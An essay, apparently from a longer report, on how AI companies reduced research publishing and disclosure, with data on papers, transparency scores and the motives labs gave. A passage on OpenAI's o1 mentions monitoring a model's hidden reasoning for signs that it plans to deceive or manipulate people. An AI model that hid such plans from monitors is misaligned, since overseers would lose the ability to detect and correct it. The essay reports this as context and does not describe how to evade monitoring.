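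That precedent makes a blanket ban on such papers unlikely, but it doesn't show what happened to the one the employee described. A lab can publish most vulnerability papers and still block an awkward one. The defence also works only for flaws that somebody can fix within a reasonable time, and it doesn't apply to a paper that simply found Gemini worse than GPT-4. Customers can't use a secret comparison to protect themselves, and Google doesn't need to warn another company before publishing its own model's weaknesses.

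### Meta's change of course

Meta, the owner of Facebook, had a reputation for openness that rivalled Google's. Its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), which Yann LeCun co-founded in 2013, produced PyTorch, a free programming tool widely used by researchers to build neural networks. Meta sold advertisements, not access to AI models, so it lost little when others used its work.

In autumn 2025 The Information reported that FAIR's papers now had to pass an additional review before publication. Two people familiar with the matter described the rule, and six said that some researchers saw it as a restriction on their freedom. Meta was pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which could help competitors. LeCun was so annoyed that in September he told colleagues he was considering resigning as the lab's chief scientist. In November he announced that he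 was leaving to start his own company, though he had also long doubted Meta's bet on language models.

A Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", according to heise's *FAIR*. That may be true, since an extra review can delay or discourage papers without forbidding any.

FAIR still existed in June 2026, when Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) named Rob Fergus as its head. By then, Meta's product side had become more secretive. In April the company introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new and very expensive Superintelligence Labs, but did not publish the model's design or code. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier open-source strategy.

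It may not be permanent. In September, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A week later, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) described Muse as a family of open-source models, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have published its current rules for reviewing papers.

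Meta's case also shows that competition doesn't have one predictable effect. A common version of the commercial argument is that leaders keep secrets while challengers publish to win attention, users and recruits. The Chinese company DeepSeek fits this pattern. In December 2024 it described its V3 model in detail, including the size, the amount of training text and the computing time, while competing directly with American labs that published none of this. Meta was also behind the leaders in 2026, but it closed its model. Competition gives a company a reason to consider what each paper is worth to it, which depends on what else the company sells and how it hopes to catch up.

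### Anonymous sources and unstated reasons

Most of the evidence about these rules comes from anonymous sources. Seven scientists are a small part of DeepMind's research staff, and people who have just had a paper rejected or have left the company are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Nobody outside the company can read the blocked papers to judge their quality. A manager may have rejected one because the experiments were poor, while its author sincerely believes the reason was commercial.

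The sources' anonymity doesn't mean they were wrong, and DeepMind's staff had reason to want it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described protests in London against contracts that forbid staff to disparage the company. These clauses cover public criticism, not scientific papers. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts for new employees. But someone who had signed the old version would hesitate to complain under their own name about a blocked paper.

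The anonymous accounts are also consistent with one another and with what managers have said openly. Three news organisations reported similar changes at two companies over two and a half years, and Dean and Shazeer confirmed the general policy at Google. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that when Dean left to start a company in August 2026, he told The New York Times that at the new firm "we might make decisions" that were not purely in its financial interest. He was talking about scientific work in general, but the remark suggests that he had felt pressure to serve Google's financial interests.

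Reasons that managers kept to themselves are harder to rule out. They might have worried that a paper would help a hostile government but preferred not to say so to researchers from many countries. They might also have had legal reasons, since disclosing a company's training data makes it easier for authors and publishers to sue.

In January 2023, a month before Dean's announcement, Hassabis told Time magazine that AI labs had to start thinking about "freeloaders", who read everyone's research but contributed none of their own. He included nation states among them, and suggested that the field might soon have to stop publishing openly. His remark supports both explanations, because freeloading is mainly a commercial complaint and a hostile state is a security concern. It is also the clearest sign that the people who ran Google's labs were not thinking only about competition, although that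 is the reason given most often in accounts of the rules they made.

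## How much publishing fell, and when

The number of AI papers has not fallen. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, and a growing share of them came with code. Companies' share of conference papers began to fall around 2020, and in 2023 the leading American labs largely stopped disclosing how they built their best models. How much publishing fell therefore depends largely on whether one counts papers or looks at what they contain.

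### Company authors at the main conferences

Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as industry-affiliated if at least one author worked for a company. The share of such papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. The language model that sorted the papers misclassified 7 of the 160 the researchers checked by hand, so sorting errors probably don't explain the trend.

They also wrote that the *number* of company papers had declined, but the chart they cite shows percentages. The number could have risen even as the percentage fell, because the conferences grew from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. For example, if 40% of papers had a company author in 2021 and 30% did in 2024 (both shares are invented), the number of company papers would have risen from about 2,650 to about 3,610.

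The total number of papers grew by a factor of 1.82 over those three years, so the number of company papers would have fallen only if companies' share had dropped by more than 45%, for example from 40% to below 22%. For the number to have fallen since 2018, when the total was 3,620, the share would have had to drop by about 70%. So companies probably had more papers at these conferences in 2024 than when the decline began.

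The share would also fall if companies published at a steady rate while universities published more. It is a poor measure of publishing by frontier labs, because a paper by nine academics and one employee of a small start-up counts as much as a paper by ten people at Google.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar peak with a different measure. They used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten conferences to identify who funded the research. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. If these conferences grew as fast between 2020 and 2022 as Coakley's five did, the number of company-funded papers hardly changed over those two years.

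Funding is an odd measure of what companies publish, because a university researcher with a Google grant has more reason to acknowledge Google's funding than a Google employee does. The figures therefore partly reflect how much companies fund universities. The ten conferences don't include NeurIPS, which was missing from the database. The data end in 2022, so they can't show any effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched that November. Gnewuch and Ruas suggested that large companies might be moving to their own publishing channels.

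Meanwhile, conference papers kept getting more open. The share of papers with open code rose by about 5.8 percentage points a year from 2019 to 2024, faster than before. Four of the five conferences introduced checklists that asked authors about code and data, but Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that these sped up the improvement. They thought a broader movement towards open science was a more likely explanation.

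At NeurIPS, papers with a company author were less likely than purely academic papers to share code in 2020 and in every year from 2022 to 2024, though they were more likely to do so in 2019 and 2021. The comparison doesn't give the size of the gap, which may have been small.

A company's average rate of code sharing can also rise while it shares less. A company might have 100 papers, 50 of them close to its products, and share code for 10 of those and 35 of the rest, or 45% overall. If it stopped publishing the papers close to its products, its rate would rise to 70%, although outsiders would get less code and half as many papers. Coakley and colleagues suspected something like this, and suggested that the company papers still reaching conferences may be essentially academic work, with code that no longer gives anyone a competitive edge.

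### Papers from five large companies

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mainly language models, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, added half a paper to OpenAI's total.

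| Company | Papers, adjusted for authorship | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

The six universities together had 3,578 papers, averaging 22 citations each. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, which raises the averages of companies that published their best-known work early. Even so, the gap in citations suggests that a lab can deprive the field of a lot by withholding a few papers.

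Publishing output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues offered two explanations: DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons, and it had changed from a pure research lab into the maker of Gemini.

But the counts also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, and the universities had no chatbot to protect. Leading universities are unlikely to have written less about language models in 2024, when the five conferences published 36% more papers than in 2023. Part of the apparent fall probably comes from gaps in OpenAlex, the free database behind most of the counts. DeepMind's count fell more steeply than the others, so some of its fall may well be real.

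Strauss and colleagues also wrote that companies increasingly kept their findings internal, but they did not measure how much research companies kept back. Their evidence was the Financial Times report about DeepMind's embargo and their own chart of falling paper counts, so their statement doesn't independently confirm what DeepMind's researchers told the newspaper.

The counts for individual companies are rough. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website. They did the same for OpenAI but not for Meta, whose total is therefore probably too low. They also left out system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

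### Start-ups that hardly publish

In July 2026 John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues posted a study on the biology archive bioRxiv of AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. They identified all 317 that existed between 1998 and 2025 and searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints in which a company researcher had played a leading role. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reproduces much of *Science* magazine's report on the study.

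The study found 2,077 publications from the companies, of which 1,389 had passed peer review and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had published nothing. Together, the companies produced only about one in 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the publications counted.

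These figures show that most valuable AI start-ups publish little scientific research, but not that they used to publish more. Many of them sell software built on other companies' models and may never have done research worth publishing.

The study also leaves out much of what frontier labs publish. It covers only private start-ups, which excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta, the companies responsible for most of the papers in Strauss's count. Ioannidis and colleagues did not track blog posts or technical reports, which are now the usual way to present a new model. They counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or last author. Xu (2026) gives the rule as first or corresponding author in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper. By either rule, a university-led paper with ten OpenAI co-authors would not count.

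### What developers stopped disclosing

A company can publish a long report on a model and still leave out what others would need to check or rebuild it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, keeps a list of notable models and what is known about each. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), used this list to track what developers released.

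In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. By 2023, most came without it. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it fully open for only 4.

Epoch AI selects models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited, so its list does not cover every model. The mix of developers has also changed. Companies alone built 87 of the 95 models from 2025, and universities alone built one. Some of the decline in open code may therefore have happened because universities mostly stopped building notable models, not because any one developer became more secretive.

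That can't explain why the other details are missing, because the same companies once disclosed them. OpenAI gave the size of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google gave the size of PaLM in 2022. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. The largest reported sizes have stayed near a trillion parameters for three years, but this doesn't show that models stopped growing, because their makers stopped reporting sizes.

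These omissions also hide training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary transformer, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text, because each parameter takes part in about six operations for each token. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Google published neither number for PaLM 2, so outsiders could not do the same sum.

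If the number and type of chips and the length of training are known, one can also estimate compute by multiplying the chips' combined speed by the training time and adjusting for idle time. If those details are secret too, Epoch AI can estimate compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is much less precise, since a lab with better methods can get the same score with less compute.

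Epoch AI searched new releases, test leaderboards and the most downloaded open models to list those trained with more than 10^25 operations, paying particular attention to companies known to have enough hardware. Developers' announcements alone were not enough to compile the list. According to Stanford HAI, American developers have not directly reported their training compute in recent years, which makes it hard to confirm that their models are still trained with more compute than Chinese ones.

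Governments and researchers can use estimates like these to judge roughly how large a model is. The estimates don't replace the lost publications, because readers can learn almost nothing about the methods from total compute.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies on their openness three times, using the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company gets one point for each of 100 items of information it discloses about its main model, from the training data to the model's effects on society.

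The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten companies. Meta scored highest, with 54 points for Llama 2, and Hugging Face came second with 53 (Fortune, 2023). Amazon scored lowest, with 12 for Titan Text (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The average was 37. It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in December 2025, when *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) described the earlier progress as having deteriorated.

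The drop from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change in company behaviour. The 2025 edition changed the questions for the first time, with new ones about how companies acquire data and monitor their models after release. It also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored in the bottom half. Midjourney and xAI got 14 points each, and without them the average would have been about 45.

The scores of individual companies are more convincing, since new entrants can't affect them. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and that of the French company Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Of the six companies scored every year, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second-to-last. New questions alone can hardly explain this reversal, because AI21 Labs was scored on the same questions and rose from second-to-last to first.

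Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) links these scores to specific decisions. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Google published its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments.

The index is an imperfect measure of publishing because companies lose points for not disclosing their electricity use or how customers use their products, which few AI papers ever covered. But companies also disclosed among the least about training data and training compute, which the GPT-3 and PaLM papers had both covered in some detail.

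Companies can do business in AI without secrecy. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score so far, and was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, as IBM does, scored above average. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, scored in the middle. Wan suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

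### The argument that publishing changed form

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told *Science* that AI research had undergone "blogification". Companies announce models and release code or data through blog posts and technical reports because peer review can take months or years, and a model may be outdated by then. Ghosh thought it mattered little whether a company published in a journal or on a blog, as long as it released enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work and build on it.

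A fall in conference papers would be weak evidence of secrecy if the same work was appearing elsewhere. The best-known paper on GPT-2 appeared on OpenAI's own website, and it taught other researchers a great deal. The Anthropic papers missing from OpenAlex were also free to read.

Google DeepMind's output also remained large, at hundreds of papers a year in 2025, according to a person close to the lab. That is plausible, since Google as a whole published 969 papers on generative AI alone in five and a quarter years, or about 185 a year, counting only its share of papers written with outside co-authors. DeepMind's output may not stay that high. Roughly Daily cites a 2026 Financial Times report that DeepMind had dismantled the AlphaFold team, which had published its work on the Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes.

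Ioannidis objected that without scientific documentation nobody can judge whether a company's claims are "real, validated, and reproducible". He had made the same complaint in 2015 about Theranos, a blood-testing start-up with no peer-reviewed studies, whose technology turned out to be fraudulent. The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies, since anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot works. But using a chatbot doesn't reveal how its developer trained it or which methods improved it.

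The new form also contains less by Ghosh's own standard. A count of documents would include one for PaLM and one for PaLM 2 and so show no change, but the PaLM 2 document omits much of what others would need to build on Google's work.

The argument therefore holds for much of the research that companies do, including a good deal of DeepMind's, but not for the methods behind their best models. The leading American labs still release documents about those models, but these no longer amount to open publishing.

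### Chinese developers

The best evidence that frontier research can still be open comes from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose report on its V3 model gave the training details that American labs were withholding. The latest models named on the chart of training data sizes in Stanford HAI's AI Index include two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. No model named there from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is newer than GPT-4.

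Ioannidis and colleagues found that Chinese unicorns consistently published more papers than American ones, and the computer vision company Megvii ranked second to OpenAI in citations. China leads the world in AI publications, and it accounted for 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

But Chinese developers are less open than their free weights suggest. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored in the bottom half of the 2025 Transparency Index, and Stanford HAI called them "quite opaque". The scores were for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team had to compile the information for both companies itself, while seven others, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports.

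The low scores are compatible with the detailed reports because a paper on how to train a model answers only some of the index's questions. The index also covers data sources, risks and effects on society.

Most Chinese developers seem to withhold their training code too. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 were recorded as lacking training code. Chinese organisations released 30 of the 95, so at least half of their models must have lacked it. Without the code, anyone who wanted to test a developer's account of how it trained a model would have to write a training program from scratch.

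Chinese companies were still releasing weights in the second half of 2026. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models so far. It is less clear whether Chinese developers still described their methods as fully as DeepSeek had in 2024. The index scores and the list of notable models both stop at 2025, and a release of weights doesn't show how fully the developer described the training.

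After OpenAI and Google stopped describing their training in 2023, researchers could still learn from DeepSeek and others how to build a model nearly as good. If Chinese developers stopped too, it would matter more, because few large companies would be left to learn from.

### When each measure turned

| Measure | Change | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| All papers at five conferences | Tenfold rise from 2014 | No fall by 2024 |
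| Share of those papers with open code | Rise from 13% to 69% | No fall by 2024 |
| Share with a company author | Decline from its peak | Between 2018 and 2021 |
| Share of papers at ten conferences with company funding | 11% to 9% | 2020 |
| Training code for notable models | From about half open to mostly withheld | Between 2020 and 2023 |
| Size and training text of leading American models | From published to withheld | Between April 2022 and May 2023 |
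| Google DeepMind's generative AI papers | Steep fall | Between 2023 and 2024 |
| Average Transparency Index score | 58 to 40, partly because of new questions and companies | Between 2024 and 2025 |

The share of papers with a company author is the only measure that could have started falling as early as 2018, the year of OpenAI's Charter and MIRI's new policy. But it covers every company in the field, most of which had never said anything about dangerous research, and it can fall without any company publishing less. So it is weak evidence that the Charter's forecast was already coming true.

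Both conference measures had peaked by 2021, at least a year before ChatGPT, so the rush to compete with ChatGPT can't have started their decline. That rush could have deepened the decline later, but this would be hard to see in the data. Researchers usually submit conference papers months before they appear, so many of the 2023 papers were already written when Google told its staff that February to hold off sharing their work. Coakley's data end in 2024, before the press reported DeepMind's embargo.

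Companies cut what they disclosed about their models much more sharply. Google did so in the 13 months between its reports on PaLM and PaLM 2, and OpenAI did so with GPT-4 in March 2023. By February 2024, Semafor was reporting that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research papers.

The clearest break in publishing came five years after OpenAI's Charter. In 2020, the company still published most of the method behind GPT-3.

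## The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave, and how to test them

When OpenAI stopped describing how it trained its best models, it named both competition and safety as reasons. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, said it did not want to speed up AI progress. Since any of these reasons could lead a company to hide its training methods, the best evidence comes from decisions that a lab worried about safety would have made differently from a purely commercial one.

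### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 gave other developers most of what they needed to attempt a copy. OpenAI reported that the model had 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, and published the settings that control how much the weights change at each step of training. It trained the model on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from a filtered copy of the web, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books that OpenAI did not identify, and the rest from Wikipedia.

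In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI also admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. Readers could check the paper's figure for training compute, 3.14 × 10^23 operations, using the usual approximation of 6 operations per parameter per training token. For 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that gives about 3.15 × 10^23.

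When OpenAI announced the GPT-3 API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, few outsiders could run such a large model, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. It gave this commercial reason for withholding weights more than two years before ChatGPT, although it still published the method.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) said that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data and refined with human feedback. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say which reason applied to which omission.

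OpenAI did share one substantial piece of research in the report. Shortly after training began, it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. It fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the error, C is the training compute and c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The prediction was very accurate. But OpenAI did not state the values of a, b and c, and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see that the method worked without learning how much compute GPT-4 had used.

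Outsiders had to guess the rest. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) uses that chart to estimate that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters, which would have required about 60 times as much text as OpenAI had for GPT-3. If GPT-4 instead used a design in which only part of the network handles each token, the estimate drops by a factor of 15, to about 1.1 trillion.

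OpenAI was more forthcoming about what its customers had to know. It stated how much text GPT-4 could take in at once. The review *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023) gives the limit as 8,192 tokens in one version and 32,768 in another.

### Sutskever's account

That same week, The Verge asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about the omissions. He called both reasons "self evident", according to the copy of the article at downes.ca. He also said "It's competitive out there", which Fortune (2023) quoted too. He said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same.

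He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change because the models were becoming more powerful and would eventually make it easy to do great harm. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy* also reported that staying ahead of the competition had come first.

Sutskever's admission that OpenAI was keeping secrets mainly from competitors is the best single piece of evidence about the company's motives in 2023. OpenAI had nothing to gain by admitting this, especially since its Charter gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less. Sutskever could have named safety alone, and few people could have contradicted him.

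The facts about GPT-4 also support his ranking. Anyone could pay to use the model, so a fraudster didn't need to know its size. Sam Altman later said training it cost more than $100 million, so only large companies and governments could have used the training details OpenAI withheld. Concern about misuse by ordinary criminals is therefore a poor explanation for withholding them.

A safety concern about other large developers is more plausible. In the week of the launch, Altman told ABC News that others would not "put some of the safety limits that we put on", Fortune reported. His concern was reasonable, but some of those developers would also compete with OpenAI for customers, so the safety and commercial reasons are again hard to separate.

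Sutskever also said OpenAI's earlier openness was a mistake: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in timboucher.ca's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*). But his private email of January 2016 had already said OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to its goal, so this may not have been a change of mind.

He then predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". That did not happen. In August 2025, after he had left the company, OpenAI itself released the weights of two language models, called gpt-oss.

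### The hidden reasoning of o1

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing, sometimes correcting its mistakes, before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this reasoning. It said it had weighed several factors, including "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

Monitoring here means reading the model's reasoning for signs that it plans to deceive or manipulate someone. OpenAI argued that this works only if the company doesn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Without that training, the reasoning may contain offensive or dangerous passages, so OpenAI did not want to show it to users.

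The competitive reason concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A competitor could send o1 thousands of hard problems, collect its full reasoning and train a cheaper model to imitate it. That model would learn much less from the final answers alone, because they don't include the steps that led to them.

Monitoring is a good reason not to train a model's reasoning to look nice, and a fair reason not to show the reasoning to everyone. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not show the full text to outside safety researchers, who would have been useful monitors. The risk of distillation explains this better, though OpenAI could still have shared the text with a few researchers under contract.

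OpenAI's later comments put more weight on competition. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed its full reasoning to users. Within two weeks Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, told users on Reddit that OpenAI would soon show more of its models' reasoning, but that showing all of it would let competitors use it to train their own models. He did not mention monitoring. Companies usually give up commercial secrets when a competitor offers something their customers want, and OpenAI agreed to show more for that reason.

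### What OpenAI discloses now

OpenAI still publishes long documents about its models' behaviour but very little about how it makes them. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, reports tests for dangerous biological knowledge, deception and other risks, but it describes the training data in a few general sentences and does not give the model's size or training compute.

OpenAI disclosed more about the gpt-oss models, including their design and the roughly 2.1 million hours of chip time used to train the larger one. Anyone who has a model's weights can count its parameters, so there was little point in hiding the size. OpenAI still kept the training data and code private.

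Some information now goes to outside evaluators instead of the public. In early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part in a trial assessment by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI had described a similar plan in the GPT-4 report, saying it would give further details to third parties who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

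### Anthropic's rule on capabilities research

A week before the GPT-4 report, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described how the company decided what to publish. It defined capabilities research as work that makes AI better at tasks in general, such as making language models more efficient or improving the algorithms that train them by reward. "We generally don't publish this kind of work", Anthropic wrote, explaining that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

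Anthropic treated safety research separately and divided it into two parts. One develops methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless. The other checks whether those methods work and looks for hidden problems, for instance by studying what happens inside a model. Anthropic said it had been releasing safety research steadily.

The rule was a change for several of Anthropic's founders. They had worked out the scaling laws, which predict how a language model improves with more compute and data, and the same team had led the training of GPT-3. OpenAI published both in detail while they were there. They had seen how quickly others could build on such papers, so they had more reason than most to fear acceleration, but they had also seen how much competitors could gain from the papers.

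Anthropic admitted that the line between safety and capabilities was blurred. It wrote that methods for making a model helpful and honest were often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable". It also wrote that people in AI safety still disagreed about whether one of the best-known methods, training on human feedback, counted as safety research. A company with such a rule has to decide whether each paper is safety or capabilities research, and its decision may depend on how much it wants to publish the paper.

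### What each motive predicts

A lab's stated reason is testable if it implies something about what the lab will withhold, from whom and for how long, and about who may see the work in private.

| Motive | What the lab withholds | From whom | For how long | Who could see it privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Whatever helps an unskilled person do harm, such as weights or ways round safeguards | Anyone who might abuse it | Until defences are ready | Vetted researchers, including some at rival labs |
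| Acceleration | Anything that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train | All developers, whether or not they compete for customers | Until safety research has caught up, perhaps forever | Evaluators and officials who don't build AI, and possibly a careful rival |
| Security | Methods and weights that a hostile state could use | Foreign governments, spies and criminals | While the hostile state is behind | The lab's own government and its allies, if they can keep secrets |
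| Commercial | Valuable methods, and results that would hurt sales | Competitors, and sometimes customers | Until competitors catch up or the method is obsolete | Partners and evaluators under contract, but not a rival |

To see how little a lab's silence about training methods proves, compare two explanations. Either fear of acceleration would have kept a lab quiet even if it had no competitors, or the lab is quiet only because it has them. New evidence should change an observer's odds like this:

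odds after = odds before × P(evidence if acceleration) / P(evidence if commerce)

Suppose that both kinds of lab would omit the training method from 95% of their reports. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and reading a hundred such reports would reveal nothing about the motive. But suppose an acceleration-minded lab would suppress an unflattering comparison with a rival 5% of the time, and a commercial lab 50% of the time. A single suppressed comparison would then shift the odds of a commercial motive from even to ten to one. These percentages are invented, but they show why DeepMind reportedly holding back a paper on Gemini's weaknesses is stronger evidence than a long list of missing parameter counts.

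The two motives also lead to different decisions when secrecy would hurt a lab commercially. A lab afraid of acceleration might delay a product that would set off a race, or withhold a discovery that it couldn't use but that would have made it famous. A purely commercial lab would launch the product and publish the discovery.

Private sharing with a careful competitor would be an even better test of a company's motives. A company that feared only reckless development could share a dangerous method with such a rival, but one protecting its profits would not. MIRI wanted to keep the option of private sharing open, and OpenAI's Charter promises to assist a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI.

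### Claude's delay, Constitutional AI and an old model

Anthropic had the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022. Anthropic says it decided to use Claude for safety research instead, and released it only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. ChatGPT came out that November and became one of the fastest-growing products in history. If Anthropic could have launched something similar months earlier, it gave up a great deal by waiting.

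This is good evidence that fear of acceleration influenced Anthropic in 2022. It concerns a product launch, but Anthropic gave the same reason for not publishing. However, the account is Anthropic's own, and a young company might also have lacked the computers and staff to serve millions of users.

The restraint did not last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, summarises a complaint that Anthropic's leaders had given investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, that it described as advancing the frontier. The critic concludes that people should treat Anthropic as a normal AI company racing to improve its models.

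Anthropic gave a possible answer in its 2023 statement, where it argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models and would achieve little by studying only systems far behind the frontier. But on that view, Anthropic's lead is good for safety, and so is anything that protects it. A company that believed this and one that only claimed to would make nearly all the same decisions about publishing. They would differ mainly when they had a comfortable lead and had to choose between using it to slow down and using it to sell more.

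Another informative case is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then trains on the improved answers. Later, an AI compares pairs of answers in place of human raters. The method saves human labour and makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, so competitors could profit from it.

A company that cared only about its lead would have had reason to keep this secret, so publishing it is evidence that Anthropic would give away something valuable if it thought the benefit to safety was large enough. The evidence is weakened because Anthropic had no product on the market yet, and because the paper brought it attention and probably recruits.

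OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 is a test of whether secrecy ends once a model is outdated. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, when several companies had better models, but still did not publish its size or training method. Neither fear of acceleration nor ordinary competition explains this well, since details of a two-year-old model would have taught leading labs little. OpenAI may have been protecting methods it still used in newer models or avoiding lawsuits over its training data, or it may simply have had no reason to publish the details.

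### METR's redacted report

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up came from using AI to do research, but was quite uncertain about this.

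METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and without it readers could not judge whether they agreed with METR's.

The reason given resembles Anthropic's 2023 rule, but the word "other" matters. A company that wanted to stay ahead would worry about other developers speeding up, but someone who fears that dangerous AI will arrive too soon should worry about every developer that is speeding up, including Anthropic, which METR had just found was doing so.

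Anthropic soon gave a commercial reason as well. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked for the full report. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, said the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White refused to hand it over and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

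What Anthropic allowed METR to publish is a little more revealing. The risk report that Anthropic published in August described the speed-up from AI as substantial but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR saw. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

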